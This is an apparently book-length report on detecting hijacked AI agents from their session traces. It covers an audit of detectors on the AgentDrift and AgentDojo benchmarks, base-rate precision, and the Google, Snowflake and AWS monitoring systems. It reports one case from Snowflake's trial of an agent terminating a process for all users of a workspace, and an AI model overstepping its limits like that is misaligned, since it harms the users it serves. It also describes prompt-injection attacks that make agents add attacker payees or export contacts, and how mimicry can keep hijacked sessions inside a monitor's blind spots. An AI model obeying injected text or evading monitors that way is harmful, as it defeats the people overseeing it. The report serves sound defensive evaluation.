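This arrangement can't catch attacks that the first detector misses. To catch session 4, the second detector would have to examine every session and use a different source, such as the mail server's record of recipients. An operator would therefore have to pay to monitor that source continuously.

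### Does staying near normal limit the harm?

Even when mimicry succeeds, staying inside the accepted region may limit what an attacker can do. Anagram's results support this for attacks that need unfamiliar code, since an attacker could not make all of the adapted worm's content look normal. Limits on arguments can have a similar effect. If Praetor permits payments only up to 550, an attacker cannot take more than that in one payment.

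The argument depends on how distance relates to harm. If a change of distance 1 adds at most C units of harm, then with k = 1, an accepted session can do at most Cθ more harm than the closest normal session. For many agent tasks, no useful value of C exists. A payment to the wrong account may differ from a normal one in a single number, and a leaked document does the same damage whether or not the tool sequence was familiar. In session 4, the distance is zero and all the harm comes from a tool-call argument the detector ignores.

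Similarity-based detection also fails when normal work is already dangerous. A database agent that routinely deletes records can do serious damage without making any unusual calls. Small harms can add up as well. For example, 100 payments of 550 total 55,000, even if each one passes the detector. A limit on total spending would address this, but a detector that scores each session separately would not. If the baseline updates itself, what counts as normal may also shift over time.

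Staying close to normal behavior therefore limits harm when the detector records the relevant quantities, ordinary sessions can do little damage, and someone monitors the total across sessions. An operator has to check these conditions for each agent, because a low anomaly score doesn't show that any of them hold.

Published evaluations provide little evidence about how agent detectors perform against attackers who adapt to them. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's included such attackers. The others may overstate how many attacks a detector would catch once attackers learned how it worked. Most of the prompt detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were optimised.

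## The October 2026 audit: rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

A detector can perform worse in operation than in a published test even if no attacker adapts to it. Real attacks are probably much rarer than attacks in test data, agents get new tools, and sessions differ between organisations. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published a study of how much these differences affect detectors of hijacked agents, which are agents that have begun to follow an injected instruction.

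### Eleven earlier evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues first reviewed eleven published evaluations of detectors that examine agent traces, including TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard and MCPShield. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to estimate how the detector would perform when attacks are rare.

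Only four of the eleven evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Six had no test on data from a second source, and the other five had only a partial one. The group found the evaluations through targeted searches, not a systematic review, so it may have missed some.

### AgentDrift and AgentDojo

The audit's own experiments used two public benchmarks. The first comes from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write 12,536 complete sessions for agents that work in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The model made up both the tool calls and their results, so no agent or tool ran.

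AgentDrift has 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions and 5,536 in which an injected instruction succeeds. In one attack, a customer asks a banking agent about a $10,000 loan and its fees. The agent checks the customer's credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The result includes a fake policy about sending information to an outside address for review, and the agent adds the address as a payment beneficiary.

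Another 1,500 sessions contain attacks that the agent refuses to follow. The last 1,500 are "hard negatives", which are harmless but contain suspicious-looking material. One includes an emailed request for a colleague to forward a document to an audit address, which is harmless because the address belongs to the user's own company. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama review the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they looked suspicious.

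The second benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), runs agents on 97 user tasks in simulations of an office suite, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulation to determine whether the attacker's goal was met, such as moving money to the attacker's account.

Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs from five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After removing runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 392 harmless runs and 2,294 in which the attack succeeded. They scored 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately.

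### The detectors

| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Behavioral model | Ten features, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of results |
| Combined model | The same ten features and the number of calls to each tool |
| Sequence model | The order of the tool names and the same ten features |
| Step-embedding model | An embedding of each step's tool name, arguments and result |
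| Word model | Single words and word pairs from the whole trace |
| AlignmentCheck | A language model's judgement of each action |

The behavioral, combined and word models use logistic regression. The sequence model, like Trajectory Guard, uses a gated recurrent unit network. The step-embedding model is a reimplementation of the detector in *DriftNet* (2026), because the original code is not public.

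None of the six is a similarity detector. All except AlignmentCheck learned from labelled attacks, so they perform misuse detection. The results on rare attacks still apply to a detector with a baseline of normal activity, because the calculation uses only a recall and a false-positive rate. The results on new tools and new benchmarks apply less directly, because they depend partly on what the models learned in training.

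For each trained detector, Abbasi and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They did not adjust it on the test data.

### Precision when attacks are rare

If a share π of sessions are attacks, and a detector has recall R and false-positive rate F, its precision is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

On AgentDrift, the combined model had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be

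(0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be attacks, and the model would catch about 15 of them. It would also flag about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, which is 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its AUROC of 0.879 doesn't reflect this ratio, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

The table applies the formula to the published rates of three models. About half the sessions in the AgentDrift test were attacks.

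| Detector | AUROC | Precision, half attacks | Precision, 10% attacks | Precision, 2% attacks | Precision, 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 74% | 24% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 80% | 31% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 94% | 63% | 24% | 1.5% |

The same sequence model's alerts would be mostly correct at an attack rate of 10% but mostly wrong at 2%. Real attack rates are unknown and could be well below 2%.

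The formula can also give the false-positive rate needed for a target precision. For half of all alerts to be correct, true and false alerts must be equally common, so πR = (1 − π)F. With an attack rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80%, F is 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.08%, which is about one harmless session in 1,250. A nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores would wrongly flag about one in 100, so its precision at the same recall would be about 7%.

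Such a low rate is also hard to verify. An operator would need about 3,700 harmless test sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.08%. The word model flagged none of the 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, but this only suggests that its false-positive rate is below about 0.4%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests prompt detectors, reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1% because an operator who screens every tool result will see far more harmless results than injected ones. Even that rate may be too high. If one result in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 9%.

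### Axelsson's base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer networks. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

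He then imagined a small computer network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught both intrusions would raise about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson cites studies of power station and factory operators that suggest most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

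Two anomaly detectors in his comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times what this network could tolerate. The hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tested came close to his requirement, but he doubted that such results would generalise, because they depended on one way of selecting data.

An agent's operator can score whole sessions instead of single calls to raise what Axelsson calls the base rate, the share of scored items that are attacks. A hijacked session with 50 calls may have only one harmful call, so scoring each call separately would add 49 harmless items.

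### Unusual but harmless sessions

The precision of 7.6% assumes that 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, as in the AgentDrift test. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

The kind of harmless work an agent does can therefore change precision threefold, even if the detector and the attack rate stay the same. An accounts assistant that handles urgent payment requests might have many hard negatives, while an assistant that looks up office opening hours might have almost none. A precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless sessions used in the evaluation.

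A nearest-neighbour detector could have the same problem if urgent payment requests were rare in its baseline, whether or not they contained alarming words.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

An agent's operator may add a calendar or payment tool after the detector's training ends. Abbasi and colleagues measure the size of this change by tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the normal training sessions:

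κ = calls to familiar tools / all calls

Coverage was reduced in steps by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test sessions. Nothing else in the sessions changed, so any loss came from the missing names.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
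| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

When every tool was familiar, the sequence model had the highest AUROC, followed by the combined model and then the behavioral model. When no tools were familiar, the order was reversed. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the combined model was no better than the behavioral one, so its information about tools had stopped helping. An operator who chose the best detector in a test with familiar tools could have the worst one after replacing more than half of the tools.

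### Inputs that training never reached

The sequence model uses the same "unknown" vector for every unfamiliar tool. No AgentDrift training session contained an unfamiliar tool, so training never gave this vector a useful value. At test time, the vector pushed harmless sessions strongly towards the attack side of the threshold.

The combined model has a similar problem. If a session has no familiar tools, all its tool counts are zero, which never happened in training. When Abbasi and colleagues held out all the tools of one domain, the zeros added a constant to every score, multiplying the predicted odds of an attack by about five to seven. A constant can't change how the sessions rank, but it pushes many harmless ones over the threshold. The ranking also got worse, because the model had fitted its behavioral weights in combination with the tool counts, and they worked less well alone.

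Dropout prevents much of the damage by hiding some inputs during training, so that the model learns to work without them. For the sequence model, the group replaced each tool name with the unknown marker 20% of the time. This kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage and did not reduce accuracy on familiar tools. The model still lost information when the names disappeared, and with no familiar tools its AUROC was slightly below the behavioral model's.

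The step-embedding model's text encoder can compute a vector for any tool name, so a new tool does not give the model an untrained input. In tests on domains it had not trained on, the model ranked sessions fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959. But all the scores had shifted, so its threshold still failed. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% for web agents, and recall fell to 34.5% for banking agents.

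These experiments are a severe test because AgentDrift's five domains share no tools. When the group held out parts of AgentDojo in a similar way, the reversal between the combined and behavioral models did not appear consistently.

### A new tool in a nearest-neighbour detector

Abbasi and colleagues did not test a nearest-neighbour detector, so we have to infer its response to new tools from the algorithm. Suppose the mail assistant's operator replaces search_mail and read_mail with find_message and open_message, which do the same jobs. The baseline still contains only session 1, which uses the old names, and the distance is the number of edits needed to turn one list of tool names into another.

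| Session | Distance with the old tools | Distance with the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 (one message read) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (contacts exported) | 2 | 4 |
| 4 (reply sent to a stranger) | 0 | 3 |

A threshold between 1 and 2 used to flag only session 3, but after the change it flags all four sessions. The theft in session 3 still has the highest score, but harmless work now scores higher than the theft did with the old tools. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would restore the earlier result in this small example, though the detector could no longer distinguish session 2 from session 1.

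If every tool is new, a session's score depends only on its number of calls, because the edit count between two lists with no names in common is the length of the longer list. A long harmless session would then look more suspicious than a short one in which the agent stole something.

The nearest-neighbour search has no trained weights, so dropout can't directly fix the problem. The operator could record normal sessions with the new tools before turning alarms on, or represent each tool by what it does, so that find_message and search_mail both count as "search mail". Embeddings of tool descriptions might do this automatically, but the step-embedding model's results suggest that the operator would still need to check the threshold. The closest evidence is from Praetor, where replacing a fifth of the tools made about a quarter of harmless tasks fail.

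Some of these alarms could be useful, because an operator who didn't install a new tool would want to know that an agent had started using it.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues next trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. For comparison, they also trained the same models on AgentDojo and tested them on AgentDojo tasks outside the training data.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
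|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

*AUROC on AgentDojo.*

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The word model had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the AgentDrift-trained model flagged no AgentDojo sessions.

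The word model did so well within each benchmark because it could use surface cues, features of the text that distinguish attacked sessions from harmless ones but are unrelated to what a hijacked agent does. On AgentDrift, "2026" was the strongest sign of a harmless session. It appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones, presumably because Llama followed a different template for each category. Removing all digits barely affected the AUROC, so many other words must have carried the same information.

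On AgentDojo, the cue was the attack text itself. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless session. A rule that checked only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appeared in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detected attempts to inject an instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already warned about another cue in AgentDrift. Many of its fictional users and their contacts appear in only one category of session. A program that copied the category of a training session with the same user and contacts was right about whether a session was an attack 86% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer. Abbasi and colleagues removed this overlap and found no clear drop in their detectors' AUROC, which suggests that the detectors relied mainly on other cues.

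*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers that use a language model's internal vectors. The probes could pass standard tests by tracking how far the conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read. Training them on harmless versions of the same tasks removed most of their reliance on these cues in applications they had trained on. In new applications, this training still reduced false alarms, but how well the probes caught attacks depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

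The failed transfer has no single known cause, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, source of traces and definition of a successful attack. Only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls used a tool from AgentDrift's normal training sessions, so unfamiliar tools may partly explain the failure of the combined and sequence models, but not that of the behavioral model, which doesn't use tool names.

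A similarity detector avoids some of this problem because its operator can build the baseline from the agent it will monitor. Surface cues can still make its test results misleading. If a benchmark's attacks contain stock phrases that never occur in harmless sessions, the embeddings of those attacks will lie far from the baseline, and the detector will appear to detect attacks in general.

### AlignmentCheck

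The exception was AlignmentCheck, a language-model reviewer from Meta. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an experimental tool that looks for signs that an agent has abandoned the user's goal. It works from written instructions and a few examples, so it needs no training on local data and no baseline.

Abbasi and colleagues gave the judge the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the latest action, and it assessed whether the latest action served a goal the user had not set. It received each action's tool name and arguments but not the result, so its input never included the injected text. A session counted as suspicious if any of its actions did.

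AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Comparing actions with the user's request may transfer better because the same comparison makes sense for any set of tools, but the study can't confirm that explanation. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined its instructions with that benchmark in mind.

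Most of the open model's alerts would still be false. It flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.096. Claude flagged only 3.8% of the harmless sessions, for a precision of about 0.32. But on AgentDrift, Claude's precision would be only 0.054, lower than the open model's 0.073. An operator therefore couldn't predict the number of false alerts from the choice of model alone.

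AlignmentCheck was better than the word model at distinguishing attacks that succeeded from attacks the agent ignored. It flagged 21% of the unsuccessful AgentDojo attacks with Llama and 6% with Claude, compared with 31% for the word model trained on AgentDojo. This matters to an operator who wants to investigate only sessions in which something harmful happened.

AlignmentCheck also depends on informative tool names. Hiding them reduced the open model's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. It would judge calls to a new tool named send_payment fairly well, but might misjudge calls to one named tool_17. Reviewing every action with a large language model takes much more computation than a nearest-neighbour search. An operator might therefore use AlignmentCheck only on sessions that a similarity detector has flagged, much as Anagram sends suspicious requests to a slower server.

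### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, described the same gap for computer networks. Researchers had published many machine-learning anomaly detectors, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning works best at finding things similar to its training examples, while an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike anything in its training data.

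They also pointed out that a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and researchers rarely have realistic data to measure these problems. The results from AgentDrift and AgentDojo suggest that most of these difficulties apply to agents too.

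The audit has some of the same weaknesses as the evaluations it criticises. It transferred detectors between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and one of the two is synthetic. There are only 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions, and GPT-4o produced 81% of the successful attacks. The group scored finished sessions, so they did not measure whether a detector could stop an attack in time, and they included no attacker who adapts to the detector. They also knew approximate results before writing some of their analysis plans. Only the plan for AlignmentCheck was complete before its experiments began.

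### Tests for a detector in use

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session. They also recommend reporting tool coverage and including a test in which many tools are new. To check whether surface cues make a benchmark too easy, they suggest running a simple word model on it and changing any cue that an attacker controls. For results on a second benchmark, they recommend a comparison with the same detector trained on that benchmark, since a failure might otherwise only mean that the task is hard.

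A team with a similarity detector can do much of this with its own sessions. It can hold out all the sessions that use one tool, build the baseline from the rest, and measure how many of the held-out sessions the detector wrongly flags. It can do the same with sessions that look suspicious but are harmless, such as password resets and urgent invoices.

The group also advises checking thresholds on local data before trusting the alerts. This is easier for a similarity detector than for the study's trained models, because the detector's threshold normally comes from local sessions. But if a team resets the threshold after every change to keep the number of alerts constant, recall may fall without anyone noticing. When the group reset the sequence model's threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, its recall at a 2% attack rate fell to between 12% and 27%. A team can detect such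 a loss only if it keeps some known attacks for testing, even though the detector doesn't need them for its baseline.

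## Google and Snowflake: anomaly detection in running agent platforms

Companies that host agents have to find harmful sessions among thousands of ordinary ones, and reviewing every session with a large language model would take a lot of computation. Google and Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data storage and analysis, both use a check that needs less computation to choose which sessions get that review. Google's check looks for statistical outliers, while Snowflake's uses a small language model to look for dangerous activity. Neither company describes comparing sessions with their nearest neighbours.

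### Google's three layers

Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection at a conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. In September it was in private preview, so customers had to request access, and Google does not appear to have released it more widely by early November. The tool monitors agents that customers build with Google's development kit and run on Google's platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers.

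1. Statistical and small machine-learning models search all traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A language model reviews those sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why in plain language.
3. If a case needs closer examination, the system analyses individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool for the next items on the list until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. With 5,000 items, this would take 50 calls. Each call is valid, and the session may contain no errors or rule violations.

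The statistical models flag the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model then identifies the pattern of starting points as systematic copying. The system reports a critical case of resource exhaustion with a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to list_inventory, restricting bulk access, and setting an alert for similar requests.

Some of the similarity detectors described earlier would miss this session. If the baseline includes a user who viewed two pages, a stide-style store with windows of two calls already contains two consecutive list_inventory calls, so the copying produces no unfamiliar windows. Cosine similarity between call counts would also miss it, because 50 calls to one tool have the same proportions as two. The edit count between the two-page session and this one would be 48.

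Google Cloud says its first layer uses "statistical and lightweight machine learning models" but doesn't name nearest neighbours, hashing or any other algorithm. The catalogue example doesn't require nearest neighbours or hashing, since comparing the number of calls with the usual number would be enough. Google also doesn't give recall or a false-positive rate, or explain how the system calculates a probability such as 95%, so an operator can't assume that 95 out of 100 such findings would be correct.

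The analysis runs separately, so it doesn't delay the agent, but the user may already have the whole catalogue before a finding appears. Help Net Security explains that an application can retrieve findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed thresholds its developer sets. Praetor instead checks each call before it runs.

To use the system, customers must record the contents of prompts and responses, which may include private messages. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A wholesaler whose buyers regularly download the full catalogue could then write a rule that accounts for this.

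### Costs and missed attacks with two stages

Neither company publishes a cost per session, but a simple formula shows when a cheap first pass is worthwhile. If the first pass costs c₁ per session, the review costs c₂, and a share f of sessions go to review, the average cost per session is

c = c₁ + f · c₂

In Advani's timings, Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per session and the fastest language-model judge took 557. If Trajectory Guard checked every session and sent 1% of them to that judge, the average would be roughly 38 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of the time needed to judge every session. Sending 20% would raise the average to about 143 milliseconds. A nearest-neighbour search can be faster than Trajectory Guard, but the operator also has to compute any embeddings it uses. These processing times don't translate directly into money.

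The two stages together also have lower recall than either one alone. If the first pass flags 80% of attacks and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the system catches 72%. But if the first pass flags 1% of harmless sessions and the reviewer dismisses 90% of those, the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, precision would rise from about 7% to 42%.

An operator can estimate how many attacks the first pass misses by also sending the reviewer a random sample of unflagged sessions. If attacks are rare, the sample has to be large to contain any.

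### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake's detector uses language models to look for dangerous activity in an agent's trajectory, the ordered sequence of objectives, decisions and actions in a session. It is not similarity-based, because it does not measure distance from a baseline. A small model screens all trajectories, and a more capable one assesses those it flags, using additional context such as the user's role and permissions.

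In October 2026, Snowflake published a review of 610 flagged sessions from its own internal data.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Snowflake cautions against expecting the same accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened or how many dangerous ones it missed, so readers can't calculate its false-positive rate or recall.

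Most of the sessions flagged in the review involved legitimate work that can look risky, such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and analysis of system logs. An engineer testing a company's defences may use the same commands as an intruder. Snowflake found that neither an agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Reviewers had to establish who had set the objective, whether the activity was authorised, and whether it had any serious effect.

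A similarity detector would probably flag different sessions, depending on how common such work was in its baseline. Like Snowflake's detector, it would lack information about authorisation, unless the operator added that to what it records.

In a separate account of the detector, Snowflake describes a trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security by attacking it. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by all of them, but it issued no alerts after taking into account what they were authorised to do. In another trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, it flagged three people. One was flagged because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace, and the other two for software development that resembled scanning a network for targets.

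To look for attacks that the first stage missed in these trials, Snowflake had three language models review every trace, including those the detector had judged benign. People then reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This process could not reveal attacks that all three models overlooked.

Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36. It also reports 98.2% accuracy with fast models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, so if fewer than 1.8% of sessions were dangerous, a program that never raised an alert would score higher.

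### Collecting normal sessions

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections because agents do different work. It suggests tracking outgoing emails and access to several customers' records for a support agent, commands and code changes for a coding agent, and database queries for a data-analysis agent. These are counts over time, not distances between sessions, but a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures distance from normal activity, also needs a separate baseline for each agent.

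In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data but gives no number of sessions. An agent with 20 sessions a day would have 280 to 560 in that time, while one with 10,000 a day would have at least 140,000. Dang recommends about 5,000 traces for Praetor, which the less active agent would need about 250 days to collect.

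The number of sessions needed also depends on the rarest legitimate task the detector should accept. With k = 5, a task needs about five stored examples to look normal. If the task accounts for one session in 1,000, the operator will need about 5,000 sessions on average to collect five examples. Four weeks of sessions can also miss a task that happens only at the end of each quarter. The operator can add examples of such tasks from a test environment, though these may differ from what users actually ask for.

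### Hard tasks and long sessions

A single baseline for an agent may still mix tasks that have little in common. Suppose the mail assistant uses about five calls to answer a message and about 60 to summarise a year of correspondence. Because summaries are rare, one that takes 60 calls may look unusual among all sessions, even though it is normal for a summary. An answer that takes 30 calls would stand out among other answers, but might not in the mixed baseline.

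Task difficulty can create the same problem. One collection, for example, contains 413,278 traces of coding agents attempting more than 51,000 software tasks, many of them several times. In a subset of 77,169 traces, failed runs tended to be longer and to use more shell commands. In pairs of one failed and one successful run from different tasks, the failed run used more commands 70% of the time. This fell to 53% when both runs attempted the same task, close to the 50% expected by chance.

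Task difficulty therefore explained most of the apparent link between heavy activity and failure. The analysis examined failed runs, not attacks, but a detector that scores the number of calls could similarly mistake difficult work for an anomaly. Comparing each session with earlier sessions of the same task or task type would reduce this error, but it would also divide the baseline into smaller groups, each of which needs enough examples.

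Some signals remained after controlling for the task. When one run of a task failed, another succeeded, and only one of the two had repeated an identical command early on, the run with the repetition was the one that failed 59.6% of the time. Such repetition could help an operator find stuck agents, but it is too weak a signal to justify an alarm by itself.

The same signal had looked close to chance in an initial sample of 2,000 traces, at 52.3%. Another signal, a long period of reasoning at the start, fell from 59.5% in that sample to 51.0% in the larger set. An operator who chooses signals based on a few hundred sessions could easily keep a useless one and discard a better one.

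### Keeping the baseline current

AWS recommends updating the baseline every week for an agent under active development, and every month or less often for a stable one. It also advises checking whether anomalies coincide with changes to the model or configuration. If alerts jump on the day a new model is deployed, the new model is a likely cause.

Frequent baseline updates can hide a gradual problem, even when no attacker is contaminating the baseline. Suppose the share of cases that an agent passes to a person rises by one percentage point a week. If the baseline contains only the previous week, each new week differs from it by only one point, although the share rises by 26 points in half a year. An operator can detect the rise by also comparing new sessions with an older, fixed baseline.

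After changing the model, instructions or tools, an operator can run past requests through the new version in a test environment and score the sessions against the old baseline. If the threshold was at the 99th percentile and about 1% of the new sessions exceed it, the old baseline probably still works. If 10% exceed it, the operator should collect new examples and set a new threshold.

Waiting for a rolling window to replace the old examples takes longer. Two weeks after a version change, half of a four-week baseline still comes from the old version. If the operator records the version with each session, they can remove those examples once they no longer represent normal activity.

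Someone also has to approve new examples for the baseline. AWS recommends that people review behavioral anomalies, but it doesn't specify who should make this decision. The team that runs the agent knows the agent's work best, but a security reviewer may be more likely to notice a harmful session. AWS recommends that more than one person approve restoring an agent's access after an alarm, and an operator could apply the same rule to additions to the baseline.

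Snowflake requires a written reason for each review decision and keeps a permanent record of it, which would also make it easier to find and remove a bad example. But not all of the 561 sessions that its reviewers judged legitimate would be safe to add to a baseline. For example, if a security engineer had permission to test a server, adding the session without recording the engineer's role could make the same activity look normal for anyone.

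AWS also recommends automatically revoking an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough. If Snowflake had done this for all 610 flagged sessions, it would have interrupted legitimate work in at least 561 of them.

### How well companies say they can define normal

*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a November survey by Abnormal AI in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and gives a lower figure, 43.6%, for those who had difficulty defining normal behavior.

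Abnormal AI sells a product that builds behavioral baselines for users, applications and agents, so it benefits if companies believe they have this problem. The answers are also self-assessments. Nobody tested the respondents' detectors, so the answers are better evidence of how confident security teams are than of how many attacks those teams would miss.

Other answers may help explain the low confidence. About 76% of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half did so for agents. Respondents most often named false positives and difficulty defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said an anomaly typically took at least four hours to investigate and resolve, although this included anomalies unrelated to AI.

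Some companies don't know which agents they have. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies should first list all their agents and give each one an owner, who would then define its normal behavior. Short-lived agents make this harder. One security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such an agent but not know which agent produced it, and therefore which baseline to use.

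### Showing a reviewer the closest normal example

A baseline can also help after an alarm, because the reviewer can compare the unusual activity with it. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that does this for computers. It monitors processes, files and network connections, and uses language-model agents only to investigate the alerts.

ProvAgent builds a separate profile for each identity, such as a program name. A neural network trained on benign activity turns the behavior of each process into a vector. For an identity c, the system averages the benign vectors to get a centre μ_c, then finds the smallest radius R_c that contains a chosen share of them. It flags a process with vector z in either of two cases:

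- ‖z − μ_c‖ > R_c, so the process is too far from the centre for its own identity
- the centre closest to z belongs to a different identity

For example, nginx is a web server, and find is a program that searches for files. If a process called nginx behaves like find, ProvAgent can show the investigator this mismatch, which is more informative than a distance alone.

One language-model agent then retrieves benign examples with similar names or vectors and compares their activity with that of the flagged process. It dismisses the alert if the difference looks like ordinary variation. Other agents investigate the remaining alerts and try to reconstruct the attack. Yan and colleagues report a minimum investigation cost of $0.06 a day. Reviewing agent sessions could cost more because they may contain far more text.

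The first stage of ProvAgent leaves many false positives to investigate. On one dataset from a military research exercise, it flagged 71 of 118 attack-related items and 6,574 harmless ones, giving a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but a precision of only 1.1%. MAGIC, a competing system, caught 115 of the 118 but wrongly flagged 394,906 items. Many of ProvAgent's false positives came from programs with similar system calls, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which waits.

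The same kind of comparison could help someone review an agent's sessions. If a detector flagged session 2 of the mail assistant, the reviewer could compare it with session 1 and see that the only difference was one fewer message to read. For session 3, the comparison would show that the assistant had listed contacts and exported a file where it normally read another message and drafted a reply. In Google's catalogue example, the closest normal session might show a user viewing two or three pages, which would make the 50 calls easier to interpret.

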